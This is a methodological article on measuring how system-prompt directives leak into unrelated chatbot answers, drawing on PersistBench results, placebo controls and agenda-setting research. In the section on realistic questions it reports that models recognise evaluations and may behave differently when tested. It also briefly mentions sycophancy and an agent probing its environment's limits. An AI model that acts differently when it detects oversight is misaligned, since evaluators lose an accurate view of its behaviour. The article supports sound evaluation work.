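The search produced 875 leakage cases. Step 4 and the removal of near-duplicates cut them to 251, the human readers cut them further to 204, and the final set has 200. Step 4 also made the test harder. The five models compared failed, on average, about 15 percentage points more often on the cases that remained after step 4 than on the cases before it.

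Each model under test answered every question three times and failed the question if any answer scored 3 or more. Inspect Evals' *PersistBench*, a public version of the test with its own rerun, explains that even one inappropriate use of a memory can have serious consequences. However, a minor, harmless leak in an otherwise good answer scores only 2, so a soup recipe with one stray sentence about heat pumps might pass PersistBench but would still raise the mention rate.

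### What the models did

The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest, at 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but such a wide range at one time suggests that a developer can't assume one model's leakage rate applies to another.

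The worst combination was facts about education and formative experiences leaking into answers about health, which happened at least 61% of the time. Educational facts also leaked into answers about social life (55%) and romance (53%), and romantic facts leaked into answers about private thoughts (53%). These percentages are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals. Nine domains make 72 ordered pairs, and 200 questions can't cover them all well, so a few questions that are unusually likely to cause leaks could put a pair at the top.

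Pulipaka and colleagues also sorted the cases by what prompted the leak. Broad themes, like Kevin and dependency, were the most common type, with 50 cases. Shared words with different meanings accounted for 32. The reported failure rates range only from 45% for invented characters to 53% for the user's beliefs. Because the search kept cases that produced leaks, similar rates are unsurprising and don't show that shared words and broad themes are equally risky for ordinary questions.

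To check whether the stored facts mattered, the researchers paired 50 questions with facts from other, randomly chosen cases. Failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12, to between 2% and 20%. These factors are approximate because the rates before swapping appear to come from all 200 questions (a rate of 59.5% is impossible with 50). The result fits the researchers' conclusion that the content of the memories drives the leaks. It also shows that the pairing matters, since random facts caused far fewer leaks than facts that a search had matched to the question. The next section describes swapped subjects as a general control, along with placebo instructions.

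PersistBench did not run the leakage questions without stored facts, so the 53% is not measured against a baseline. It did this only for its other main test, on sycophancy, where models flatter a user's stored beliefs instead of answering objectively. Five models still failed about 30% of those questions with the memories removed. The judge could still see the beliefs, and it may have mistaken coincidental agreement for flattery. An answer is very unlikely to name Kevin by coincidence, but the judge might also mistake coincidences for leaks when the apparent leak is vaguer.

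Single questions are probably adequate for a first test of a directive, since failure rates changed little when the questions came at the end of longer conversations. The researchers placed 50 of the leakage questions at the end of conversations with three to five user messages and measured failures on the last answer. In some conversations, a simulated user led up to the question naturally, and in others the earlier messages were about something unrelated. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked each question alone three times, at least one answer failed for 64% of the questions. At least one answer failed in 66% of the natural conversations and 70% of the ones that changed subject.

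Paraphrasing the questions moved most rates by only a few points. Replacing the ChatGPT-style system prompt with one modelled on Claude's or Gemini's moved some by up to 12 points, in no consistent direction. A plain rerun can also give a different result. Inspect Evals got 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, where Pulipaka and colleagues had 17.5%, and 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, where they had 59.5%. A difference of a few points between models on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

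### Why 53% is not an everyday rate

Pulipaka and colleagues describe the leakage cases as realistic but "curated to expose challenging cases", and say their failure rates partly reflect the benchmark's difficulty. So the headline figure does not mean that half of ordinary answers leak.

Part of the figure comes from counting a question as failed if any of its three answers fails. Counting each answer separately gives a median of 28% and lowers Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 59% to 32%. If its three answers to each question failed independently, a 32% failure rate per answer would produce a 69% rate per question (1 − 0.68³). The actual rate of 59% suggests that some questions tend to fail repeatedly while others rarely do.

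The judge was also a little stricter than a human rater. In a check of 52 answers, it marked 25 as failures and the human marked 20, as inferred from the published agreement figures.

Selection probably matters far more, and OpenAI's figures show how large its effect can be. Its "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On those prompts, 16.9% of GPT-5.4's answers broke the rules on violence, about 1,200 times the rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic (13.7 per 100,000 answers). The ratio was about 330 for harassment and about 60 for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model had no failures on the Challenging Prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 answers in traffic. Because the ratios vary this much, no single factor could convert one set of figures into the other.

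OpenAI also warns in its GPT-5.2 system card that error rates on its difficult test set are "not representative of average production traffic". Hard cases aren't very reliable for predicting whether a problem will get better or worse, either. Of the 13 misbehaviours whose real rates changed by at least half from one model to the next, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change for 7, and the replayed traffic did so for 12.

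None of these figures concern leaked topics, and nobody has published a rate for everyday conversations to compare with PersistBench's 53%. The everyday rate could be anywhere from slightly to far lower.

### Testing the on-topic questions too

A model can score well on leakage by ignoring its system prompt. GPT-4o leaked on only 13% of the PersistBench questions, the second-best result, but on 100 other questions where the stored facts were useful, it failed to use them properly 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on 18% and failed on just 2% of those other questions, yet a test of leakage alone would rank it below GPT-4o.

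Developers can make the same mistake when they try to fix a leak. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that compared each stored fact with the user's question and passed on only the facts that were similar enough in meaning. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6, the average leakage failure rate fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful facts rose from 20% to 97% because the filter was removing nearly every fact.

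The 97% figure also comes from hard cases. The instructions for writing the helpful questions called for the fact and the question to use different words, such as "pooch" in one and "canine" in the other, which makes relevant facts harder to find for a filter that relies on similarity. A second filter, in which a small language model chose the relevant facts, reduced leakage less but also blocked fewer helpful facts. Leakage failures fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful facts rose from 19% to 27%.

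Instructions involved a similar trade-off. One told the model to ignore all memories by default, which reduced both leakage and useful personalisation. A longer instruction, generated by an optimisation program from examples of failures, balanced the two better by distinguishing relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Most of its benefit came from two of the five models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An instruction that limits leakage on one model therefore needs to be tested again on others.

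In the invented example, the developers might change the directive to "Mention the grant only if the user asks about heat pumps." This would probably reduce leakage, but it would probably also make the assistant mention the grant less often to the people it is for, those with a 20-year-old boiler who have never heard of heat pumps. To detect this, the on-topic questions should include some that avoid the directive's words, such as "The radiators take hours to warm up. What can I do?"

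### Weighting the groups by traffic

A good test set contains far more near misses than ordinary traffic does, so its raw average overstates the everyday rate. The correction is to measure leakage separately in each group and weight it by that group's share of real off-topic conversations:

everyday rate = sum over the groups of (traffic share × leakage)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developers test 1,000 off-topic questions and find 4% leakage in the near group, 0.6% in the middle group and 0.1% in the far group.

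| Group | Leakage | Share of traffic | Contribution to everyday rate | Test questions | Expected leaks in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 300 | 12 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 25% | 0.15% | 300 | 1.8 |
| Far | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 400 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.42% | 1,000 | 14.2 |

The raw average is 14.2 leaks in 1,000 answers, or 1.42%. The everyday rate is 0.42%, less than a third of that.

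Near misses are still worth the extra questions because they make up 5% of the traffic but almost half of the leaks, and a purely random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 50 of them. For the far group, however, 400 questions are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. The number of answers each group needs is a separate calculation.

The shares have to come from real traffic, for instance from a random sample of recent conversations labelled by hand. They can easily be wrong, and an error changes the everyday rate. If near conversations turn out to be 10% of the traffic and far ones 65%, the rate rises from 0.42% to about 0.62% with no change in the assistant. Shares also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many misbehaviours varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain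 part of that. A household assistant will get more questions about cold rooms in January than in July, so a summer test should use winter shares if the directive will still be running in winter.

The weighted rate shouldn't replace the separate ones, because a low weighted rate can hide a much higher rate in near conversations. An everyday rate of 0.42% includes one unwanted mention in every 25 near conversations, so a tenant who keeps asking about a cold radiator might see several.

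### Making the questions realistic

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that evaluators found Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarking on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, mostly when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

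Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

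It isn't clear how much this matters for leakage. There is less reason for a model to hide a remark about heat pumps than to hide a lie. But if a model detects a test, it might follow the words "when users ask about home heating" more closely, which would make the measured leakage rate too low. Realistic questions are a sensible precaution. They can also include the typing errors, pasted emails and double requests found in real messages, any of which could affect how the model handles a condition.

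Written questions can imitate these features. The assistant should answer them under its full system prompt, because the directive alone would be easier to notice and less like the product. Testers can then use Williams and colleagues' check, which is to mix the written questions with real ones and ask a model to tell them apart. Any written question that the model easily picks out needs rewriting.

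## Setting up the comparison

A tester who runs the off-topic conversations once with the heat-pump directive and once without it will see a difference, but won't know what caused it. Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so some of the difference may be chance. Adding almost any line to a system prompt can also change the answers. And a result for one wording of the directive may not hold for another. To tell these possibilities apart, the tester needs several versions of the system prompt, called conditions, all run on the same conversations. The added lines below are invented.

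| Condition | Added line | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | | |
| Repeated baseline | None | Baseline | Chance variation |
| Directive | "When users ask about home heating, mention that a government grant can help pay for a heat pump." | Baseline | Total leakage |
| Placebo | "When users ask about library opening hours, mention that the times can change on public holidays." | Baseline | Effect of adding any line of this form |
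| Swapped subject | "When users ask about gardening, mention that a council voucher can help pay for a compost bin." | Placebo | Effect of promoting an offer |
| | | Directive | Effect of heat pumps as the subject |
| Paraphrases | "If someone wants advice on heating their home, tell them about the government's heat-pump grant." | Directive | Effect of the wording |

### Repeating the baseline

The simplest extra condition is a second run of the baseline. If heat pumps come up in 4 of 1,000 answers in the first run and 9 in the second (invented numbers), then a count of 10 with the directive added doesn't show that the directive leaks.

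Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, doesn't remove this noise. Willison quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, so identical requests can produce different answers. The tester should therefore mix baseline and directive runs over the same period instead of running the baseline at night and the directive in the afternoon.

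Noise varies a lot between tests. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each, at temperature 0, on 150 tasks that required calling a software tool. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between right and wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) cites a much noisier benchmark, where the difference between two conditions had a median spread of 14.4 percentage points across identical reruns, and 32.7 in the worst case. Tool calls leave little room for variation, so ordinary chat answers will probably be less steady than the results on the tool-calling tasks.

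Scoring also adds noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge model scored the same answers twice. The average moved by about a point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. A leakage rate can therefore be fairly reliable even when the list of conversations that leaked is not. The repeated baseline needs both new answers and new scoring, or it will miss part of the noise.

### Placebos and swapped subjects

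A placebo instruction shows how much the answers change when the system prompt gets an extra line about something irrelevant. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations. The placebo, of about the same length, only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both texts changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the reminder substantially increased the features for analysis and causal reasoning. Without the placebo, the researchers might have credited the reminder with changes that any instruction would cause.

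Some studies use random text of the same length instead. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this for experiments that add worked examples to a prompt, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of a longer prompt. For a directive, matching the length isn't enough. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 20 short system prompts in 17 open models and measured the share of each model's layers where the activations changed noticeably. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, and formatting instructions changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, although they were slightly longer than the persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8). All these prompts were short, so length could still matter when comparing a line with a page. But a placebo for the heat-pump directive should be another "when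 users ask about" sentence, not gibberish or a request for a friendly tone.

Even an irrelevant line can have a strong effect. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that had nothing to do with a task but raised the model's score on it. Their prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B an average of 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts. On one science benchmark, prompts made mostly of gibberish did as well as readable ones. However, the search kept the best of dozens of candidates, and prompts found for one model mostly worked badly on others, so a placebo written without such a search will probably have much less effect. Using two or three placebos on different subjects is a sensible precaution, because a single one might happen to affect the model.

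A placebo that looks the same as the baseline in 200 conversations may still differ from it slightly. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports a main comparison that changed the content, instruction and length of a prompt all at once, so the study added a condition with only the instruction. It detected no effect, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove there was none.

The swapped-subject line keeps more of the directive than the placebo does. It still promotes an offer of money, but for compost bins. PersistBench's swapped memories served a similar purpose. With invented results for two entries on the list of expected leaks, the conditions might come out like this:

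| Condition | Mentions heat pumps or the grant | Gives an unrequested money-saving tip |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Repeated baseline | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Placebo | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Swapped subject | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Directive | 3.1% | 5.0% |

The 2.7 points of heat-pump leakage come entirely from the subject. The 3.0-point rise in money-saving tips comes mostly from promoting an offer, which accounts for 2.5 points. Having an extra line adds 0.1, and heat pumps add 0.4, which is not much more than the 0.2 that separates the two baselines. Developers who wanted fewer tips would have to change the sales pitch, since changing the product would hardly help. The tester should also count mentions of compost bins in the swapped condition. If compost bins appear in unrelated conversations as often as heat pumps do, the sentence probably leaks regardless of its subject.

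Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, ran a stricter swap that changed only one attribute of a described user. The prompt described the user as either fond of risk or averse to it, and the model chose between a bright orange and a dull grey phone case that were otherwise equal. The attitude to risk shifted unrelated choices in all 13 models tested. The researchers then told five of the models that the user had no preference about the unrelated feature, such as colour. In 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model, changing the user's attribute still shifted the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. A developer who tries to fix a leak by adding "don't bring up the grant in other conversations" should therefore test the new line as another condition. Ren and colleagues also checked each time that the description still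 affected choices about risk, for the same reason that a leakage test needs on-topic questions.

### Paraphrasing the directive

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so they recommended reporting the range of results over several formats.

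Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. With a rigid method that compared the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A search for the words "heat pump" is similarly rigid. If one paraphrase makes the assistant write "air-source system", the search will undercount the leakage.

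Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation, though. People who checked a sample of answers from Hua and colleagues' study gave the same verdict across all 12 templates on only 73% of questions. Average accuracy was stable partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

Several 2026 studies show the same combination of steady averages and changing answers:

- On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, according to Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.
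- In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), three rewordings of a system prompt reproduced the original yes-or-no label for 84.3% to 88.7% of 1,000 tasks.
- In Chen, Qian and colleagues' audit, harmless rewordings moved each model's average by two points at most.

Chen, Qian and colleagues nevertheless say that rewording adds 11 to 58 times as much noise as rerunning. That ratio seems far too high, because it compares single answers with averages. Their rewording figures measure the spread of individual answers, and the smallest, 5.2 points, corresponds to 2 changed answers out of 750. Their rerun figures measure the spread of the average over 150 tasks, which varies about 12 times less (√150) than a single answer. On a common scale, rewording adds roughly 1 to 5 times as much noise as rerunning.

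Occasionally, a rewording nearly eliminates the behaviour a test is measuring. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of AI agents given little direction, the main behaviours persisted through every rewording, but the number of turns one model spent probing the limits of its environment fell from about three per run to almost none.

The most dramatic case comes from *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026), which studied whether models abandon correct answers. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. When a model was right, the next message put forward a wrong option, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to it. For Qwen3-8B in Twi, a language of Ghana, one message endorsing the wrong option produced a switch in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%), while a paraphrase of that message produced a switch in only 2 (4.2%). This was a small model in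 a language that most models handle poorly, and the researchers present the result as extreme. But wording also mattered in their main experiment, where three planned versions of the English messages gave effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points.

None of these rewording studies counted how often an instruction's subject leaked into unrelated conversations. Most of the stable results come from tasks with a correct answer, which keeps the model's answers consistent whatever the wording. Nothing similar keeps the rate of stray heat-pump remarks steady, so leakage could easily be more sensitive to wording.

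Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical reason why prompts with the same meaning can have different effects. If x and y are the model's internal representations of two such prompts, then approximately

|log p(x) − log p(y)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖x − y‖

where p is the probability of a given next word and the gradient shows how strongly that probability responds to small changes in the representation. If the model placed all paraphrases close together, the right-hand side would be near zero and their outputs would have to match. Liu and Chu found that language models spread them out instead. The formula sets only an upper limit, so it allows large differences without predicting them.

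A paraphrase is useful only if it keeps the meaning of the original. "Mention the heat-pump grant whenever it seems relevant" is a different directive, because it drops the condition about home heating. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) screened for such changes. One model rewrote each of 285 questions, and two others separately checked that the rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and changed more than trivial details of the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that failed a check with either judge, which left 262, and read 50 of those themselves. They detected no reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models they tested. Two colleagues can check a set of four or five paraphrases of one directive by hand.

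What the paraphrases are for depends on the claim. If the company will release one exact wording, the leakage of that wording is what matters, and the paraphrases only show whether a later edit could change it. A claim about heat-pump directives in general needs several wordings. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, the variance of the estimated leakage is

σ²(conversations) / N + σ²(wordings) / V + σ²(interaction) / (N × V)

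for N conversations and V wordings. Adding conversations does nothing to the middle term. If leakage typically varies by 1 point from wording to wording, a test of one wording has an error of about 1 point even with a million conversations, while four wordings reduce it to half a point.

Developers may also use the paraphrases to find the version that leaks least. That version will usually seem to leak less than it really does, because it was selected partly by luck, so developers need to test it again on fresh conversations.

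### Removing lines and testing combinations

A system prompt contains many lines, and the directive may not be the only one responsible for a leak. The usual way to investigate is ablation, removing one line at a time and rerunning the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example, which divides an arithmetic prompt into three parts, removes each in turn and samples five answers each time. Removing the first part changed one of the five answers, removing the second changed all five, and removing the third changed none.

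Ablation measures what a line contributes when all the others are present, which can differ from what it does alone. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) tests both. The researchers ran a full six-component prompt, six versions that each left out one component, and six that each included only one.

Suppose the household assistant's prompt also contains the line "Look for ways to save the user money." With new invented numbers, off-topic answers mention heat pumps at these rates:

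| | Without the money line | With the money line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the directive | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| With the directive | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Each line alone adds 0.1 points. If they worked separately, the two together would give 0.3%. The actual rate is 1.0%, so 0.7 points come from the combination:

interaction = (1.0 − 0.2) − (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.7

Someone who tested the directive in a prompt without the money line would find almost no leakage. Ablating the full prompt would reveal the leak, but the results would be misleading. Removing either line lowers the rate by 0.8 points, so each seems responsible for nearly all of the 0.9-point rise, even though most of that rise occurs only when both lines are present. If either line were enough to cause the whole leak, removing them one at a time would show no effect. Something like this happened with *NoeVera* (2026), an AI system with several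 search components. Removing any single component lowered its score by at most 0.03, but replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12.

Testing every combination, as in the table, is called a factorial design. Awuni and colleagues used one with two factors: whether the message presented the wrong option as a possibility or as correct, and whether it asked the model to verify the question independently. The models chose the wrong option at these rates:

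| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as a possibility | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Presented as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Asking the model to verify reduced switching by 17.4 points on average, even though the request seems neutral. It also nearly doubled the effect of presenting the option as correct, from 20.5 points to 40.2. A researcher who had put "verify independently" only in the control message could not have separated these effects. For the same reason, "check that your answer is relevant" would be a bad placebo for the heat-pump directive, since it could suppress leaks by itself.

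A factorial design doubles in size with each added line, so four lines have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes the common shortcut of running a carefully chosen 8 of the 16. This keeps the effect of each single factor separate from the effects of pairs, but the effects of pairs overlap with one another, so the tester may learn that some combination matters without learning which. For a directive, it is usually easier to pick two or three suspicious lines, such as those about money, energy or being proactive, and test each with and without the directive.

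### Matching the product

Other choices can change the result even when the directive stays the same, so the safest approach is to copy the product's settings and run every condition under them.

**Position and length.** Usama and Chang cite 2025 research in which the effect of a system prompt depended on where it was placed. The directive should therefore be tested in the position it will have in the product, with the placebo in the same position. The test should also include the rest of the product's prompt. One line about heat pumps makes up much more of a two-line prompt than of a 4,000-word one, and a short prompt lacks the other lines that the directive might combine with.

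**Reasoning.** Some models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can turn this on or off. Messing recommends treating reasoning as a separate factor instead of averaging over it, because it may change what the test measures. In the game of Taboo described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule far more often without reasoning. If the product uses both modes, the tester needs a leakage rate for each.

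The test should run on the same model version as the product, because effects can differ widely between models. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the effect of presenting the wrong option as correct ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points across seven models. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, and an update halfway through the test could look like an effect of the directive. Chen, Qian and colleagues guarded against such replacements by recording the model identity returned with every answer and setting their software to stop if it changed.

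The comparison can use replayed or live conversations. A replay gives every condition the same earlier messages, so it isolates the directive's effect on the next answer but misses how an early leak affects later answers. In a live conversation, a homeowner might respond to a leaked mention of a heating grant by asking "What grant?" Heating is then the subject, so the next mention is legitimate.

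Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain that randomly assigning people to an instruction gives a fair estimate of the instruction's effect, but not of the effect of the conversation that results. In their example, a chatbot is told to be rude. A therapist steers it back to politeness, while an internet troll makes it ruder, so two people in the same condition have very different conversations. For the household assistant, randomly assigning live users to the directive or the baseline would show how much the directive raises heat-pump mentions overall. It wouldn't show that early mentions cause later ones, because conversations with an early mention may involve more users who like talking about their houses.

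Replaying conversations with an edited history can answer that question. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text, in one version repeating the text until it matched the length of the original. A tester could take live conversations where the assistant brought up heat pumps early, replace that reply with one of equal length that doesn't mention them, and generate the next answer with each version. The tester would also need to check the user's later messages, since a leftover "What grant?" would bring the subject back.

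## Scoring how much attention a subject gets

After collecting answers to the same questions under each version of the system prompt, the tester scores the answers. The mention rate is the simplest score, but it counts a soup recipe with one closing line about grants the same as a recipe with three paragraphs about them. Agenda-setting researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because they needed to compare what the news emphasized with what the public considered important.

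### The Chapel Hill study

The field began with McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, although 45 leaned towards a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

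McCombs and Shaw also collected political news from nine sources that served the town: five newspapers, two magazines and two evening television programmes. Coders sorted the voters' answers and the news items into the same 15 categories, and marked each news item as major or minor. A television story was major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. Coders judged newspaper stories by their position, headline width and amount of political content. Smaller political items were minor. The coders' reliability was above 0.90.

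This produced two agendas, one showing how much attention the media gave each issue and the other how much voters gave it. The correlation between them was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations are less impressive than they look because the paper's breakdown of campaign issues names only five (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a close match is easier to get with five issues than with fifty. The correlation with voters also varied a lot between individual sources. For major items, it was 0.96 for the New York Times but only 0.30 for Time and for Newsweek.

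McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove that the media had set the voters' agenda. Editors and voters might have reacted separately to the same events, or editors might have chosen stories to suit their audience. They thought both explanations unlikely, since few voters could follow a national campaign except through the media, and earlier studies had found that editors and audiences disagreed about what was newsworthy. They did test another rival idea, that voters notice mainly the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred party. However, the study did not test whether changing the news would change voters' priorities.

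### Changing the news on purpose

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what seemed to be recordings of the previous evening's news on four consecutive days, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive. Participants rated the importance of several national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

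In the first experiment, 13 people saw stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 saw no stories about defence. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight problems and stayed in about the same place in the control group's. In the second experiment, with groups of 14 or 15, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about defence. Stories about inflation had no detectable effect. Participants had already given inflation an average of 18.5 out of 20 for importance, so its score had little room to rise.

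These groups were very small, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to each version of the news, so there were even fewer independent units. Later work has mostly supported the idea, though. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw describe the evidence from scores of studies as mixed but generally in favour of a link between media and public agendas, often a causal one, especially for issues that most people don't experience directly.

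A leakage test resembles the New Haven experiment more than the Chapel Hill survey, because the tester inserts the directive and keeps everything else the same. The Chapel Hill study is still useful for its method of coding texts. The inflation result matters for leakage tests too, because a directive can't raise a subject's mention rate much if nearly every answer already mentions it.

### Prominence within an answer

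The major and minor categories are easy to adapt to the invented household assistant. A mention of heat pumps or the grant could count as major if it appears in the first sentence, has its own heading or takes up at least a fifth of the words, and as minor otherwise. This coding would distinguish between two wordings of the directive that both leak into 3% of off-topic answers, where one mostly adds closing asides and the other opens recipes with a sales pitch.

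Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, developed a more detailed method for answers to contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They started with a fixed list of arguments for and against each proposal. A judge model then read every answer and decided whether it asserted each argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. From these judgments and a word-by-word labelling, they calculated five things:

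- Coverage: the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts.
- Priority: whether an argument survives when the model has to answer in as few as 50 words.
- Elaboration: the share of the answer's words spent on an argument.
- Position: which side's argument comes first.
- Assertion asymmetry: how far the balance between the sides shifts when dismissed arguments no longer count.

Elaboration needs a rule for words that serve two arguments at once, which Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan split evenly:

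share of the answer = (words about this argument only + its portion of shared words) / all words

In a 200-word soup recipe with a 20-word sentence about the grant, the grant's share is 10%. But the share depends heavily on the answer's length. With no word limit, Grok 4 wrote 181 words on average and Kimi K3 wrote 441, so the same 20-word sentence would be 11% of a typical Grok 4 answer and under 5% of a typical Kimi K3 answer. If a directive makes answers shorter, the share of every remaining sentence rises. The tester should report the number of words about the subject as well as the share.

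The five measures can give different results. All eight models in the study emphasized socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments more, whether measured by coverage, priority or elaboration. But the average social lean was larger than the economic one on priority (0.30 against 0.18) and smaller on elaboration (0.23 against 0.31). Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report the measures separately for this reason, and a leakage test should do the same rather than combine them into one score.

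A word limit is a useful test of a directive, since an assistant that still mentions the grant in a 50-word soup recipe has to leave out part of the recipe. One trial isn't enough, because an argument counted as a top priority only if it appeared in at least half of a model's answers at every short length. The models with the most top-priority arguments were generally those whose answers varied least, so the measure partly reflects consistency.

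None of these measures captures how strongly an answer pushes a subject. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, note that one strongly worded sentence can outweigh a dozen mild ones. They had language models read whole party manifestos and judge how much each issue mattered to the party. The models' estimates matched those of human experts less closely than similar estimates of the parties' positions had. The position estimates had correlated with the experts' at around 0.90 for five of the six issues. An overall grade for how hard an answer pushes heat pumps is worth collecting, but it seems a less reliable basis for a release decision than counts of mentions and words.

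### The subject and its attributes

A directive can also change what the assistant says about heat pumps without changing how often it mentions them. Agenda-setting researchers distinguish emphasis on a subject from emphasis on its attributes, and call the latter the second level of agenda setting. For example, a newspaper might cover a candidate as often as before but write more about their experience and less about their ideology.

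The attributes that coverage emphasizes can affect how important people think the whole subject is. Weaver and colleagues describe a study of Texas between 1992 and 1994, when the share of people naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to over a third, although the crime rate was falling. Public concern correlated with the amount of crime coverage at 0.70, and with the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people at 0.78. The small difference between these figures is only weak evidence that the threatening stories mattered more. In Germany in 1990, the tabloid Bild increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany, but its readers came to consider them less important. The researchers thought this was because the coverage was so optimistic.

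Attributes of a subject should be scored as a share of all the answers in the test, as the subject itself is. For heat pumps, the attributes might include the grant, running costs, noise and performance in cold weather. Comparing these only among answers that mention heat pumps can mislead. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 answers mention heat pumps without the directive, and 20 of those mention noise. With the directive, 100 of 1,000 mention heat pumps, and 22 of those mention noise. The share of heat-pump answers that mention noise falls from 50% to 22%, as if the assistant were hiding a drawback, but the share of all answers that mention noise rises slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%. The first share falls because the directive adds many brief remarks about heat pumps that don't mention noise.

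### Why a ranking can hide a leak

Many agenda-setting studies compare the order of subjects on two agendas. Applied to a leak, that method can fail completely. In this invented example, the tester has coded the main subject of every paragraph in the assistant's off-topic answers:

| Subject | Share without directive | Share with directive | Difference in points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
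| Food | 30% | 28% | −2 | −0.10 |
| Repairs | 25% | 23% | −2 | −0.11 |
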